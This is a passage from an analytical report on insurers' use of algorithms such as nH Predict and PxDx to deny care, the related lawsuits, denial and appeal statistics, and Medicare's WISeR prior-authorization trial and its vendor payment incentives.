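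Several of the named patients have died. Frank Chester Perry was himself a plaintiff in the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), but his estate had replaced him by the time of UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). JoAnne Barrows, the first named plaintiff in the similar case against Humana, has also died, and her estate continues the suit. These deaths show how little a lawsuit can do for a patient who needs a few more weeks of care now. People who need a nursing facility are often very ill, so the deaths don't show that a denial harmed anyone.

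On February 13, 2025, the Minnesota court dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims against UnitedHealth because the federal Medicare Act overrides state law on these matters. Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* reports that two claims survived, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. In the contract claim, as Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, the plaintiffs say that nH Predict made the coverage decisions, although clinicians were to make them according to the plan's materials.

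The case therefore depends on who made the decisions, and the court could rule for the patients without finding that any particular decision was medically wrong. The plaintiffs' main way of calculating damages doesn't require such a finding either. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the promised claims review. That argument applies equally to members whose care the plan approved. Winning on it would establish that the promise was broken, but not how often the software made errors.

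The court's orders on evidence may be more informative. On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge at least partly granted the plaintiffs' requests for documents in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The subjects listed in HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) include how the algorithm works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgment. UnitedHealth then got an extra month, until April 29, to produce the documents. Its lawyers gave the reason that some of the records went back nearly nine years, according to a filing quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

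In the most recent dispute, UnitedHealth wants to argue that members can't sue over a premium that the company filed with a regulator, a defence known as the filed-rate doctrine. On September 1, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the company to raise this defence and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to name their experts (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The plaintiffs have yet to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of all affected members.

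The Humana case, in Kentucky, is at a similar stage. *Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that Humana uses nH Predict "in place of real doctors". DistilINFO reports that Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings let the suit proceed in August 2025 even though the patients had not exhausted their Medicare appeals. The deadline for requesting class certification was June 25, 2026, but the plaintiffs told the court in May that they needed more time. Both sides then asked for a new timetable, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

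Humana argues in the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025) that a court would have to compare each person's medical records with the nH Predict output to find out who, if anyone, was injured. The argument serves Humana's interest in avoiding a class action, but it has some force. In the example of the ten patients, one patient lost 19 days and six lost none under the same rule, and only their records could show which patients had lost days.

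### UnitedHealthcare's denial rates

The Senate subcommittee asked UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together cover nearly 60 percent of Medicare Advantage members, for data that insurers don't have to publish. Its staff also reviewed more than 280,000 pages of company documents. No Republican staff signed the report. However, Republican Senator Josh Hawley later joined the subcommittee's former chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, in pressing the same three insurers for records, according to Blumenthal's office (*Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*).

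UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7 percent of requests for post-acute care in 2019, 10.9 percent in 2020, 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Its overall denial rate barely changed over the same period, from 7.3 to 7.6 percent. Post-acute requests are a small part of the total, so a regulator who saw only the overall rate would have missed the increase.

The three insurers' rates differ widely by type of facility. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities offer more intensive therapy than nursing facilities, and long-term acute care hospitals treat people who remain critically ill for weeks.

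| Share of requests refused | UnitedHealthcare 2019 | 2022 | Humana 2019 | 2022 | CVS 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 1.4% | 12.6% | 7.1% | 6.3% | 18.8% | 19.7% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 71.4% | 55.4% | 51.3% | 39.3% | 48.1% |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 53.7% | 83.7% | 57.3% | 61.4% | 61.7% | 72.5% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities grew ninefold from 2019 to 2022. The insurer received 272,687 requests in 2022 and refused about 30,500 more than it would have at the 2019 rate. In traditional Medicare, an average stay in such a facility cost about $14,650 in 2022, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of nursing and therapy visits at home. Private plans negotiate their own prices, but they probably save a similar proportion when a patient goes home instead.

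These are initial refusals, and some patients may have won on appeal. The figures also don't show how many of the refused patients needed the facility.

### Whether automation caused the increase

UnitedHealthcare began planning in March 2021 to move post-acute care to naviHealth, and 2022 was the first full year of the new arrangement. In the same months, a company committee was considering the "HCE Auto Authorization Model", which sorted requests into those to approve automatically and those to "force pend", or hold for staff review.

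The committee's minutes from April 2021 contain the most direct evidence that software increased denials. In early tests, the model had sped up handling and led to "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more refusals. The company explained the increase by saying that the original reviewers had missed evidence against the treatment. It may have been right, since a search tool can find a line in a long record that a tired nurse overlooks. But the minutes record no independent check of the extra refusals, or any search for missed evidence in the patient's favour. The committee tentatively approved the model the following month.

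The Senate subcommittee does not claim that the model caused the rise in post-acute denials, and its data give reasons for caution. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, yet its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities fell slightly between 2019 and 2022. CVS denied a larger share of these requests than UnitedHealthcare in every year, although it had automated relatively few of its decisions about facilities. UnitedHealthcare's rate had already risen from 1.4 to 4.1 percent in 2020, before it moved the reviews to naviHealth.

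The data also count only refusals to approve admission to a facility, not decisions to end coverage during a stay, which nH Predict is best known for. The patient from 2019, for example, lost coverage after more than two weeks in a facility. An insurer that approved every admission would have a denial rate of zero in this table even if it cut every stay short.

Weaker requests from hospitals seem unlikely to explain the whole increase in UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care. The company received 27 percent more requests in 2022 than in 2019, and if the additional ones were weaker, the denial rate would have risen even with unchanged standards. But to account for the whole increase, UnitedHealthcare would have needed good reason to refuse about three-quarters of the additional requests, and the subcommittee found no sign that members had become less in need of such care.

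An insurer can also increase denials without new software. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose from 39.9 percent in 2020 to 61.4 percent in 2022, after training sessions in which it reminded reviewers how expensive these hospitals were. In one script, Humana told them that "a vast majority of these cases" would not qualify. Part of the rise was a return to normal, because Humana had relaxed some of its requirements during the pandemic and its rate was already 57.3 percent in 2019. Still, if training can increase denials, a rise in denials at another company is weak evidence that an algorithm caused it.

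The figures are much better evidence that insurers had an incentive to refuse expensive care than of how the refusals came about. Refusals were far more common for an expensive kind of care at all three companies, even though the companies used different software and working methods. An insurer could isolate a tool's effect by assigning similar requests at random to reviewers with and without it, then asking independent clinicians to judge both sets of decisions.

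### Batch denials at Cigna

Cigna's PxDx is rule-based software that makes no forecasts. *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes how it worked, based on interviews with former employees. Cigna keeps a list of the tests and procedures it accepts for each diagnosis. The algorithm compares each claim with the list and flags those that don't match. A company doctor then signs off on the flagged denials in batches.

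According to internal records that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reviewed, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, whereas reading each file for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, rejected about 60,000 claims in a single month, including that of a patient named van Terheyden, who suspected that nobody had looked at his case carefully.

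Cigna replies that it uses the technology to verify coding, The Hospitalist reports. This would be a reasonable use of a matching system. If a clinic types the wrong diagnosis code, a computer can find the mismatch as well as a doctor can, without opening the patient's file. But a mismatch can also mean that the doctor had a good, unusual reason to order the test, and that reason would be in the file. ProPublica reports that Cigna rejected the claims on medical grounds, and many states require a medical director to look at the patient's file for such decisions.

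Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, have sued the company in federal court in California. They allege that it broke state insurance rules by failing to give claims a "thorough, fair, and objective" review.

The evidence about PxDx is in some ways stronger than the evidence about nH Predict, where the software's role has to be inferred by comparing its forecast with the date coverage ended. The PxDx records give the number of denials and the time spent on each, and a doctor can't exercise medical judgment in 1.2 seconds. However, the records do not show how many of the 300,000 claims Cigna should have paid. PxDx dealt with requests for payment, so a denial typically left a patient with an unexpected bill, whereas a patient whose nursing-home coverage ends may have to leave before she can walk.

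### What appeals can and cannot measure

Former Cigna employees told Rucker and colleagues that the company knew many patients would pay the bill rather than appeal. A denial may therefore stand because the patient never contested it, which complicates the obvious measure of a review system's success, the share of denials that stand.

KFF's figures for Medicare Advantage show how misleading that measure can be. With an appeal rate of 12 percent and an overturn rate of 82 percent, 1,000 denials work out as follows:

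appealed = 1,000 × 0.12 = 120

reversed = 120 × 0.82 ≈ 98

left standing = 1,000 − 98 = 902

An insurer that scored its software by the share of denials that stand would therefore record a success rate of about 90 percent, even though it loses four out of five appeals. Of the 902 denials that stand, 880 were never appealed.

The 82 percent is no better as an error rate, because the 120 appealed denials are not typical of the 1,000. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong. If the practice forgot to attach a test result and sends it with the appeal, the insurer may have been right both to refuse at first and to approve later.

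Appeals alone leave the true error rate almost completely open. Suppose that every reversal corrects a mistake and that every denial upheld on appeal was right. If all the unappealed denials were also right, the error rate would be about 10 percent. If they were all wrong, it would be 98 percent. The two invented plans below have identical appeal statistics:

| Per 1,000 denials | Plan A | Plan B |
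|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 130 | 600 |
| Appealed | 120 | 120 |
| Reversed | 98 | 98 |
| Left standing | 902 | 902 |
| Wrong and left standing | 32 | 502 |

A better method is to examine a sample of all denials, whether or not anyone appealed. The federal health department's inspector general did this for prior authorization requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2019. According to the Senate subcommittee, 13 percent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, which would amount to 84,812 requests over the year. This puts the industry as a whole much closer to Plan A than to Plan B. However, the sample covered all kinds of care, and the inspector general named post-acute care among the areas where wrongful denials were most likely. The 13 percent figure may therefore be too low for the patients in the nH Predict lawsuits. The sample also predates the rise in UnitedHealthcare's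 denial rate.

In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare staff met to discuss how machine learning could identify the post-acute cases most likely to end in an appeal. One of them described the aim as "making the correct decision early in the process", and part of the plan was to collect better clinical information at the start, which would help patients. But if the software only identified who was likely to appeal, the insurer could approve those people and refuse the rest. In Plan B, the insurer would approve the 120 people who would have appealed, and they would get their care sooner. The remaining 880 denials would all stand, giving the plan a perfect score even though 502 of them would be wrong.

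### Approvals by software, denials by people

UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS told the subcommittee that their automated systems can only approve requests, and that a physician makes every final denial on medical grounds. The subcommittee accepts that this may be true "as a technical matter", but objects that software can influence a denial without issuing one.

The most direct way for software to affect denials is to select which requests a person will examine. UnitedHealthcare's auto authorization model took into account how often reviewers already refused a service and how much potential the company saw for "Fraud, Waste and Abuse". Suppose a plan receives 1,000 requests, and its reviewers refuse a quarter of those they see. If the software approves 700, the reviewers see 300 and refuse 75. If the plan adjusts the software to approve only 400, they see 600 and refuse up to 150. The adjustment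 could double the number of denials even though the software itself denies nothing. The real increase would probably be smaller, because the software had rated the additional 300 requests as fairly safe to approve.

Insurers can reasonably answer that reviewers would see all 1,000 requests without the software, so every automatic approval spares a patient some delay and some risk of refusal. This is true as long as the plan would have reviewed the same requests without the software. At CVS, the number of post-acute requests subject to prior authorization grew by 57.5 percent between 2019 and 2022, while enrolment grew by roughly 40 percent. For surgery and similar procedures, its other main category, CVS expected 16 percent more Medicare Advantage requests in 2019 with 9 percent fewer reviewers, and the subcommittee credits automation with making this possible. If software lets a plan require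 approval for more services than its staff could otherwise handle, some patients face a review only because the software exists.

CVS's documents also show why a plan might set such a system to approve few requests. In October 2022, the company estimated that automatically approving up to 174,000 inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 per case. It credited 225,000 denials of the same type of claim with saving $2.5 billion, or about $11,100 per case. These figures cover the company's entire insurance business, including Medicare Advantage. At those values, automatically approving one admission that the company would have preferred to deny cancels the staff savings from about 145 automatic approvals.

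CVS had seen the same problem in 2019, when it tested a model for approving inpatient requests at two settings. It counted an automatic approval as a "Mistake" if its staff thought the request should have been refused. For Medicare Advantage members, the cautious setting had a mistake rate of 1.5 percent and saved about $3.6 million, while the more generous one had a mistake rate of 2.1 percent and lost more than $400,000. Mistakes were ten times as common for post-acute care as for ordinary hospital admissions, so a later presentation suggested automatically approving 12.2 percent of all Medicare Advantage requests but only 2.0 percent of the post-acute ones. The calculation weighed staff costs against medical costs. CVS did not count it as a mistake when a patient waited in a hospital bed for a review that ended in approval.

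CVS did not use this model for admissions during the years the subcommittee studied. It introduced a version in May 2023 for skilled nursing facilities only.

Software can also affect a denial through what the reviewer sees. At CVS, reviewers could see notes showing what the automated systems had recommended, although the company says it didn't direct reviewers to read or rely on those notes. Managers can also add pressure to deny requests without mentioning software. In January 2022, a senior CVS employee proposed a goal for how often staff should refer requests to doctors. The employee's boss replied that the company wanted fewer unnecessary referrals and, on the subcommittee's reading, implied that the doctors' denial rate would show whether the effort had succeeded. By that measure, the system for choosing referrals looks more accurate every time a doctor denies a request, even if the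 patient needed the care.

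## Medicare's trial of AI review with vendors paid from averted spending

Private insurers' documents show that the insurers had a financial reason to refuse expensive care, but rarely state how much money a single refusal was worth. In January 2026, Medicare began a trial that ties a payment to each refusal. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, pays technology companies a share of what it would have spent on treatments they refuse to approve. The trial, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), applies to traditional Medicare, which seldom required prior authorization before.

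### What the vendors review

Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* lists a different vendor for each of the six states: Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona. CMS selected services that may do little for some patients and have a history of waste or fraud. They include skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and epidural steroid injections for pain. The trial excludes emergency care and services that would be risky to delay.

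CMS originally announced 17 kinds of service for the trial (Homchick and Forsyth, 2025, *CMS Launches WISeR Model to Curb Overuse of Medicare Services*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the trial, counts 13 in the first year. In April 2026, CMS postponed the review of deep brain stimulation and a procedure for narrowing of the spine to allow more time to prepare (Georgetown CHIR, *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*).

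Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent nationwide on the selected services in 2024. Their average price per service had risen from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* predicts only a modest effect in the first year, partly because prior authorization doesn't lower prices. CMS also changed the payment rates for skin substitutes nationwide around the time the model began.

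### From request to appeal

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives a doctor who plans an epidural injection two options. One is to ask for approval first. The vendor then checks the request against Medicare's existing coverage rules and should normally answer within three days, or within two if waiting would endanger the patient. An approval lasts 120 days. Software may help with the review, but the vendor cannot refuse a request on medical grounds until a licensed clinician has examined it.

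Or she can give the injection and submit the claim. Medicare's regional claims contractor then holds the claim while the vendor asks for the patient's records. If she doesn't send them within 45 days, the contractor denies the claim. This route avoids a delay before treatment but leaves her unsure of being paid.

A doctor whose request is refused can resubmit it as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the specialty. To file a formal appeal, she must first treat the patient, bill Medicare and receive the denial that automatically follows. No appeal is therefore possible if she won't treat the patient without assurance of payment.

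### What a vendor earns from a refusal

For each refusal of a prior authorization request that qualifies, CMS pays the vendor:

payment = B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × q

B is the regional benchmark, the average amount Medicare recently paid in that state for an encounter with that service, excluding the patient's share. The discount d is the proportion of claims for the service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. It keeps the vendor from being credited with savings Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier q is 1 if the vendor earns at least 85 percent of the available quality points, 0.95 for 60 to 84 percent, and 0.9 below that. When the vendor refuses a bill for treatment already given, B is instead the amount Medicare would have paid on the bill.

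The dollar amounts in this example are invented. Suppose an injection has a benchmark of $1,000, the discount is 5 percent, and the vendor has full marks for quality. The vendor then earns $1,000 × 0.95 × 0.25 = $237.50 for a refusal. If each review costs the vendor $30, the possible results are as follows.

| Vendor's decision | Payment kept | Review costs | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves the request | $0 | $30 | −$30 |
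| Correctly refuses it, and the refusal stands | $237.50 | $30 | $207.50 |
| Wrongly refuses it, and nobody contests the refusal | $237.50 | $30 | $207.50 |
| Wrongly refuses it, then approves a resubmission | $0 | $60 | −$60 |
| Wrongly refuses it, and the doctor wins a claims appeal | $0 | $30, plus the cost of supplying records | −$30 or worse |

A vendor earns the same from a correct refusal as from a wrongful one that nobody contests. Compared with approving a valid request, a wrongful refusal gains $237.50 if it stands and costs an extra $30 if the doctor resubmits successfully. Let p be the probability that she does. The refusal pays better than approval when

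(1 − p) × $237.50 > p × $30

which is true for any p below 89 percent. If the clinician who must review each refusal adds $50 to its cost, the threshold falls to 70 percent. A vendor may still approve valid requests because its clinicians take their duties seriously or because it fears an audit, but the payment by itself favours refusal unless most wrongful refusals fail.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that the design discourages wrongful refusals. Vendors bear the cost of every resubmission, lose payment for refusals that a doctor gets reversed, and receive only one payment per patient for a given service. But in the example, a resubmission costs little compared with the payment. The single-payment rule may also have a gap, because under the participant guide, a request that arrives more than 120 days after the first decision counts as new for payment purposes. The vendor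 could then approve the new request and keep the payment for the earlier refusal, even though the patient had waited four months. A second refusal might earn a second payment.

The quality adjustment is also small. A vendor with 1,000 refusals that stand, at $237.50 each, would earn $237,500. If its quality score fell to the lowest band, it could make up the loss with 112 more refusals. CMS has stronger sanctions: it can withhold payment altogether or remove a vendor from the trial. How well those work depends on how often its audits find wrongful refusals.

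Averted spending is a proxy for eliminating wasteful care, and it can differ from what Medicare saves. If the patient who doesn't get the $1,000 injection has $600 of physical therapy instead, Medicare saves $400, but the vendor's payment is still based on $1,000. If doctors stop requesting injections that they expect the vendor to refuse, Medicare saves money and the vendor earns nothing. Medicare's regular claims contractors have no such stake because CMS pays them based on what their reviews cost, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) explains in a decision reproduced in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026).

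In July 2026, vendors were due to begin exempting doctors from review if they had made at least ten requests and had at least 90 percent of them approved. At the invented prices above, a vendor would welcome this, because ten reviews cost it $300 and one refusal brings in $237.50. But a quarter of the 2024 average price of a skin substitute is $5,300 before adjustments, enough to pay for 176 reviews. A vendor would have reason to keep reviewing a doctor who orders skin substitutes, and the vendor's own decisions determine whether she reaches 90 percent.

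### Delays and denials in the first months

The first months went badly in most of the states. Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six vendors about problems. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson's November 2026 report in Newsweek, describes the letters, which became public through EFF's lawsuit.

| Vendor | Problem that CMS raised | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|
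| Genzeon | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility"; had fixed most causes |
| Zyter | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Joined a month late; the faults were technical and didn't affect clinical review |
| Virtix | Blank or incomplete letters; questionable patterns of denials | None in the released records |
| Innovaccer | Online portal still not working on the extended deadline of February 5 | None in the released records |

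About a month before the launch, Innovaccer had warned CMS that its software was unfinished. According to EFF, the company planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Yet in March, Ohio providers complained that patients were in pain while waiting for answers, and one described cases that had waited more than six weeks for a tracking number. Delay can therefore harm patients even when the vendor does not intend to refuse requests.

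According to the records, two vendors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. These refusals were not necessarily wrong, since CMS chose these services because it suspected waste, and vendors may also refuse a request for technical errors in the paperwork.

The best-known approval figures come from a Washington Post investigation in Texas. According to AASM, the professional body for sleep medicine, which cites EFF's complaint, Cohere Health approved 62 percent of requests initially and 84 percent after human review. Private Medicare Advantage plans approve 92 percent nationally, but that figure covers many services not suspected of being wasteful, so even a fair reviewer in WISeR could have a lower rate.

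How the 22 percent in between came to be approved matters a great deal. If the software approved 62 percent at once and clinicians approved another 22 percent before Cohere sent any refusals, those patients only waited longer. If Cohere refused them first, it later reversed more than half of its initial refusals. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, a newsletter article critical of the trial, describes the 62 percent as approvals on the doctor's first try, which fits the second reading. Cohere says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals".

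Hospitals and doctors elsewhere also report long waits. The Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals in April, and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who opposes the trial, published the results. The hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. The Seattle Times interviewed a patient who waited more than two months for a treatment that let him walk without pain. Physicians in Arizona said they spent over an hour on the phone to arrange a discussion with a reviewer, then waited weeks for it.

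KFF Health News reported critics' fears that such delays could cause irreparable harm and even death, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. These accounts show that some patients waited in pain, but not how often this happened, because people with bad experiences are more likely to come forward. Hospitals also lose revenue when procedures don't go ahead. Some of the trouble could be temporary, as Genzeon and Zyter claim. CMS says it continues to review feedback and will refine the trial.

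### Fewer procedures, for better or worse

A less selective source is a research letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, published in the Journal of the American Medical Association in October 2026. They compared how use of WISeR services changed in the six states with how it changed in the rest of the country, using records from more than 2,198 hospitals and 49,300 clinics. For example, if injections fell by 140 a month in a trial state and by 20 elsewhere, this method would attribute 120 of the decline to the trial.

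HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports the results for January to June. Visits for epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent from the earlier level, and visits for the other services fell by 19.5 percent. Arnold Ventures funded the study. One author disclosed ties to Arnold Ventures and the other to a Blue Cross insurer.

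The decline is good evidence that the trial reduced care, but not that it reduced waste. Neprash says the researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was "wasteful or necessary". Some of it may only have been delayed, because the study covers the months with the worst backlogs. If so, use should partly recover in later data, unless doctors have stopped offering the treatments. The wait for approval might also have deterred patients whether or not they needed an injection.

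CMS chose the trial states rather than assigning them at random. It told providers that it had picked states that would be feasible to compare with others, and its map marks the comparison states, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026). This design can give a reasonable estimate of the effect on use if the two groups of states would otherwise have followed similar trends. Spending is harder to interpret because of the new prices for skin substitutes. A nationwide price cut would reduce spending most in states that used these products heavily, and an evaluator could mistake that difference for an effect of the trial.

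Medicare's claims can also show whether patients later had surgery or went to hospital more often, but not how much pain they were in, and pain is the main reason for many of these treatments. Finding out how many denials were wrong would require reviewing a sample of them, as the inspector general did for Medicare Advantage.

EFF lists contracts for an official evaluation among the records it obtained, but the results are not yet available. CMS will calculate the vendors' final payments for the first year only after April 29, 2027, the deadline for doctors to resubmit requests from the last quarter of 2026.

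### Attempts in Congress to end the trial

In May 2026, GAO concluded that the notice announcing WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress. Democrats in both chambers then introduced resolutions to overturn it. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against taking up the repeal (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

Opposition in the House was less partisan. On June 9, the Republican-led Appropriations Committee adopted by voice vote an amendment that would bar federal money for WISeR or anything similar in traditional Medicare, according to National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026). The spending bill containing it stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap law that left the trial running.

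EFF's lawsuit seeks documents and doesn't ask the court to stop Medicare's trial. Congress's next opportunity to end the trial is the spending bill that must replace the stopgap that expires on December 11, 2026. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027. If Congress cuts off the money soon, evaluators will have data mostly from the trial's troubled first year and will struggle to separate the effects of paying vendors for refusals from the effects of a rushed launch.

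## What happens when the two sides' systems meet

The billing studies examine providers' software, while the court records and Medicare's trial concern payers' software. Researchers know much less about what happens when both sides use software on the same request or bill. Most of the evidence on this comes from surveys, executives' descriptions of each other, and one closed workshop.

### How common the tools are

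Insurance regulators from 16 states surveyed large health insurers about AI, and 93 companies answered. According to Mello and colleagues, 37 percent used AI for prior authorization and 44 percent for deciding claims. Other figures from the same survey are much higher because they count different things. Humphreys (2025) gives the regulators' summary in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, and the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026) adds percentages for the 76 companies that sell individual plans.

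| Share | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 92% | All insurers: using AI for anything, planning to, or planning to explore it |
| 84% | All insurers: using AI for some purpose |
| 71% | Sellers of individual plans: using or exploring AI for utilization management |
| 68% | Sellers of individual plans: using or exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests |
| 37% | All insurers: using AI for prior authorization |
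| 12% | Sellers of individual plans: using or exploring AI to deny prior authorization requests |

In PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, the law professor Jennifer Oliva treats the regulators' 71 percent figure as the share of insurers that already use AI, but it includes companies that are only exploring it. The regulators also counted ordinary regression models as AI, and they asked about individual, employer and student plans rather than Medicare Advantage.

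On the provider side, hospitals' use of predictive AI for billing grew by 25 percentage points between 2023 and 2024, according to ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology policy. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5 percent of hospitals had text-generating AI in their records systems in 2024. HIT Consultant (2026) cites a survey in which 37 percent of health systems used generative AI in billing and collections, and 45 percent used AI to work on denials.

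The Peterson Health Technology Institute calls AI scribes standard across health systems, but individual doctors report less use. According to National Law Review's *AI in Medical Documentation and Coding*, the share of clinicians using AI for documentation and coding rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026. The figures come from the American Medical Association (AMA), the main doctors' organization, whose *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) relies on self-reports from 1,692 physicians. Both accounts can be right, because a health system counts as a user even if only some of its doctors have the tool.

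If insurers and health systems were paired at random, about one pair in six would have AI in both the insurer's prior authorization and the health system's work on denials (0.37 × 0.45 ≈ 0.17). This estimate is rough because the two surveys are from different years, and because large organizations, which handle the most requests, are probably more likely to have the tools.

Each side says the other is ahead in AI. Dennis Laraway, Cleveland Clinic's finance chief, says providers "are chasing this a bit" (Becker's Payer Issues, *Where payers stand in the 'AI arms race' with providers*). Fawad Butt, a former data chief at UnitedHealthcare, says providers adopted AI faster (Healthcare Brew, *The AI arms race between insurers, providers has begun*). Spending estimates don't show which side is right. CNA reports that Menlo Ventures, which invests in AI companies, estimated that providers spent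 about $1.3 billion on health care AI in 2025 and payers about $50 million. But UnitedHealth Group alone hopes to invest nearly $1.5 billion in AI in 2026, so Menlo's estimate probably leaves out much of what insurers build for themselves.

### Accounts of "bot wars"

In January 2026, the Peterson Health Technology Institute brought together senior leaders from health systems, health plans, technology developers, investment firms and federal agencies. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Several described "bot wars", in which automated replies multiply the messages about a single prior authorization request. One provider said their review queue keeps growing because the bots keep asking questions.

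The institute concluded that AI may make prior authorization cheaper for individual organizations but has not reduced costs for the system as a whole. It based this conclusion on a lack of evidence for savings rather than a measurement of total costs. It says there is no evidence yet that faster steps lower the average cost per claim once software costs are included, and that it is too soon to tell whether organizations will recover their investment. The institute writes that automation "could increase" the back-and-forth, but Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026) reported that the institute had found that AI was already causing the increase.

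Anonymous testimony is good evidence that something has happened somewhere, and people may speak more frankly when nobody can quote them by name. Advisory Board's *AI scribes can save providers time, but are the costs worth it?* reports that the institute's director, Caroline Pearson, said investors, plans and providers all agreed in private that scribes increase coding intensity. The admission is more believable because providers gain nothing by making it. The accounts of bot wars are weaker in this respect because each side can blame the other.

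Such testimony can't show how often these exchanges occur or how many extra messages they add. Readers can't check whether two stories describe the same incident, and organizations whose systems work together smoothly may have had less to say. Even on coding intensity, where the participants agreed, Pearson told Axios that there was not yet good data for 2025.

Insurers initially deny more than 15 percent of Cleveland Clinic's claims, but fewer than 2 percent remain denied after appeals. For every 1,000 claims, both sides therefore work on at least 130 denials that are later reversed. Laraway, the hospital's finance chief, calls this effort unsustainable for the hospital and arguably for the insurers too. He doesn't say how much of it involves AI, and his position gives him an interest in making denials look pointless.

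By contrast, in its test of approval software at the same hospital, Optum Rx reported 88 percent fewer appeals and 68 percent fewer denials for missing information. These results are self-reported and come from a small pilot, but they suggest that automation on both sides need not increase disputes, at least when the disputes are about paperwork rather than whether the patient needs the drug.

### One bill, step by step

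Disputes over office visits are the easiest to follow, because the two sides have described their moves in public. A typical exchange would go like this:

1. A scribe's fuller note moves a visit from level 3 to level 4 or 5. Bobby DuPre, a medical information officer at the health system FMOL Health, names this as one of three ways that scribes raise costs.
2. The insurer's algorithm flags the doctor's bills as outliers and pays them one level lower. Advisory Board puts the average difference at $50 a visit.
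3. The practice may not notice. Hardy (2026), in *Are payors downcoding your evaluation and management services?*, warns that some insurers record the cut as an ordinary contractual adjustment, so a practice has to compare every payment with the amount it expected.
4. The practice sends more records or appeals. Hardy puts the sum at stake at $15 to $75 per claim, often less than the cost of an appeal, and many practices therefore accept the cut. Software changes that calculation. The physiotherapy chain Renew Wellness says a tool called Spry has cut its work on authorization requests and appeals from hours to minutes.
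5. The insurer receives more appeals and adds software of its own. Butt describes a "deluge" from providers whose software "essentially keeps appealing everything". He co-founded a company that sells AI agents to both sides.

This sequence is pieced together from several organizations' accounts and does not trace a single bill. The steps fit together, and the last ones feed back into the first. Hardy, a partner at an accounting and consulting firm, advises practices to respond to downcoding with regular audits of their notes and more documentation training. Centene's chief executive told investors that the company is adding AI to its payment checks to keep pace with hospitals.

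### Insurers' downcoding policies

*The payer moves quietly cutting reimbursements* (Becker's ASC) describes programmes at four insurers, and *BCBSIL's New Downcoding Policy Raises Reimbursement Concerns Ahead of New Illinois Restrictions* (National Law Review) covers a fifth insurer.

| Insurer | Policy | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna | From October 2025, lowers high-level visits that don't meet its complexity standards | Paused for California HMO plans during a state review; Maryland fined Cigna $80,000 and made it stop |
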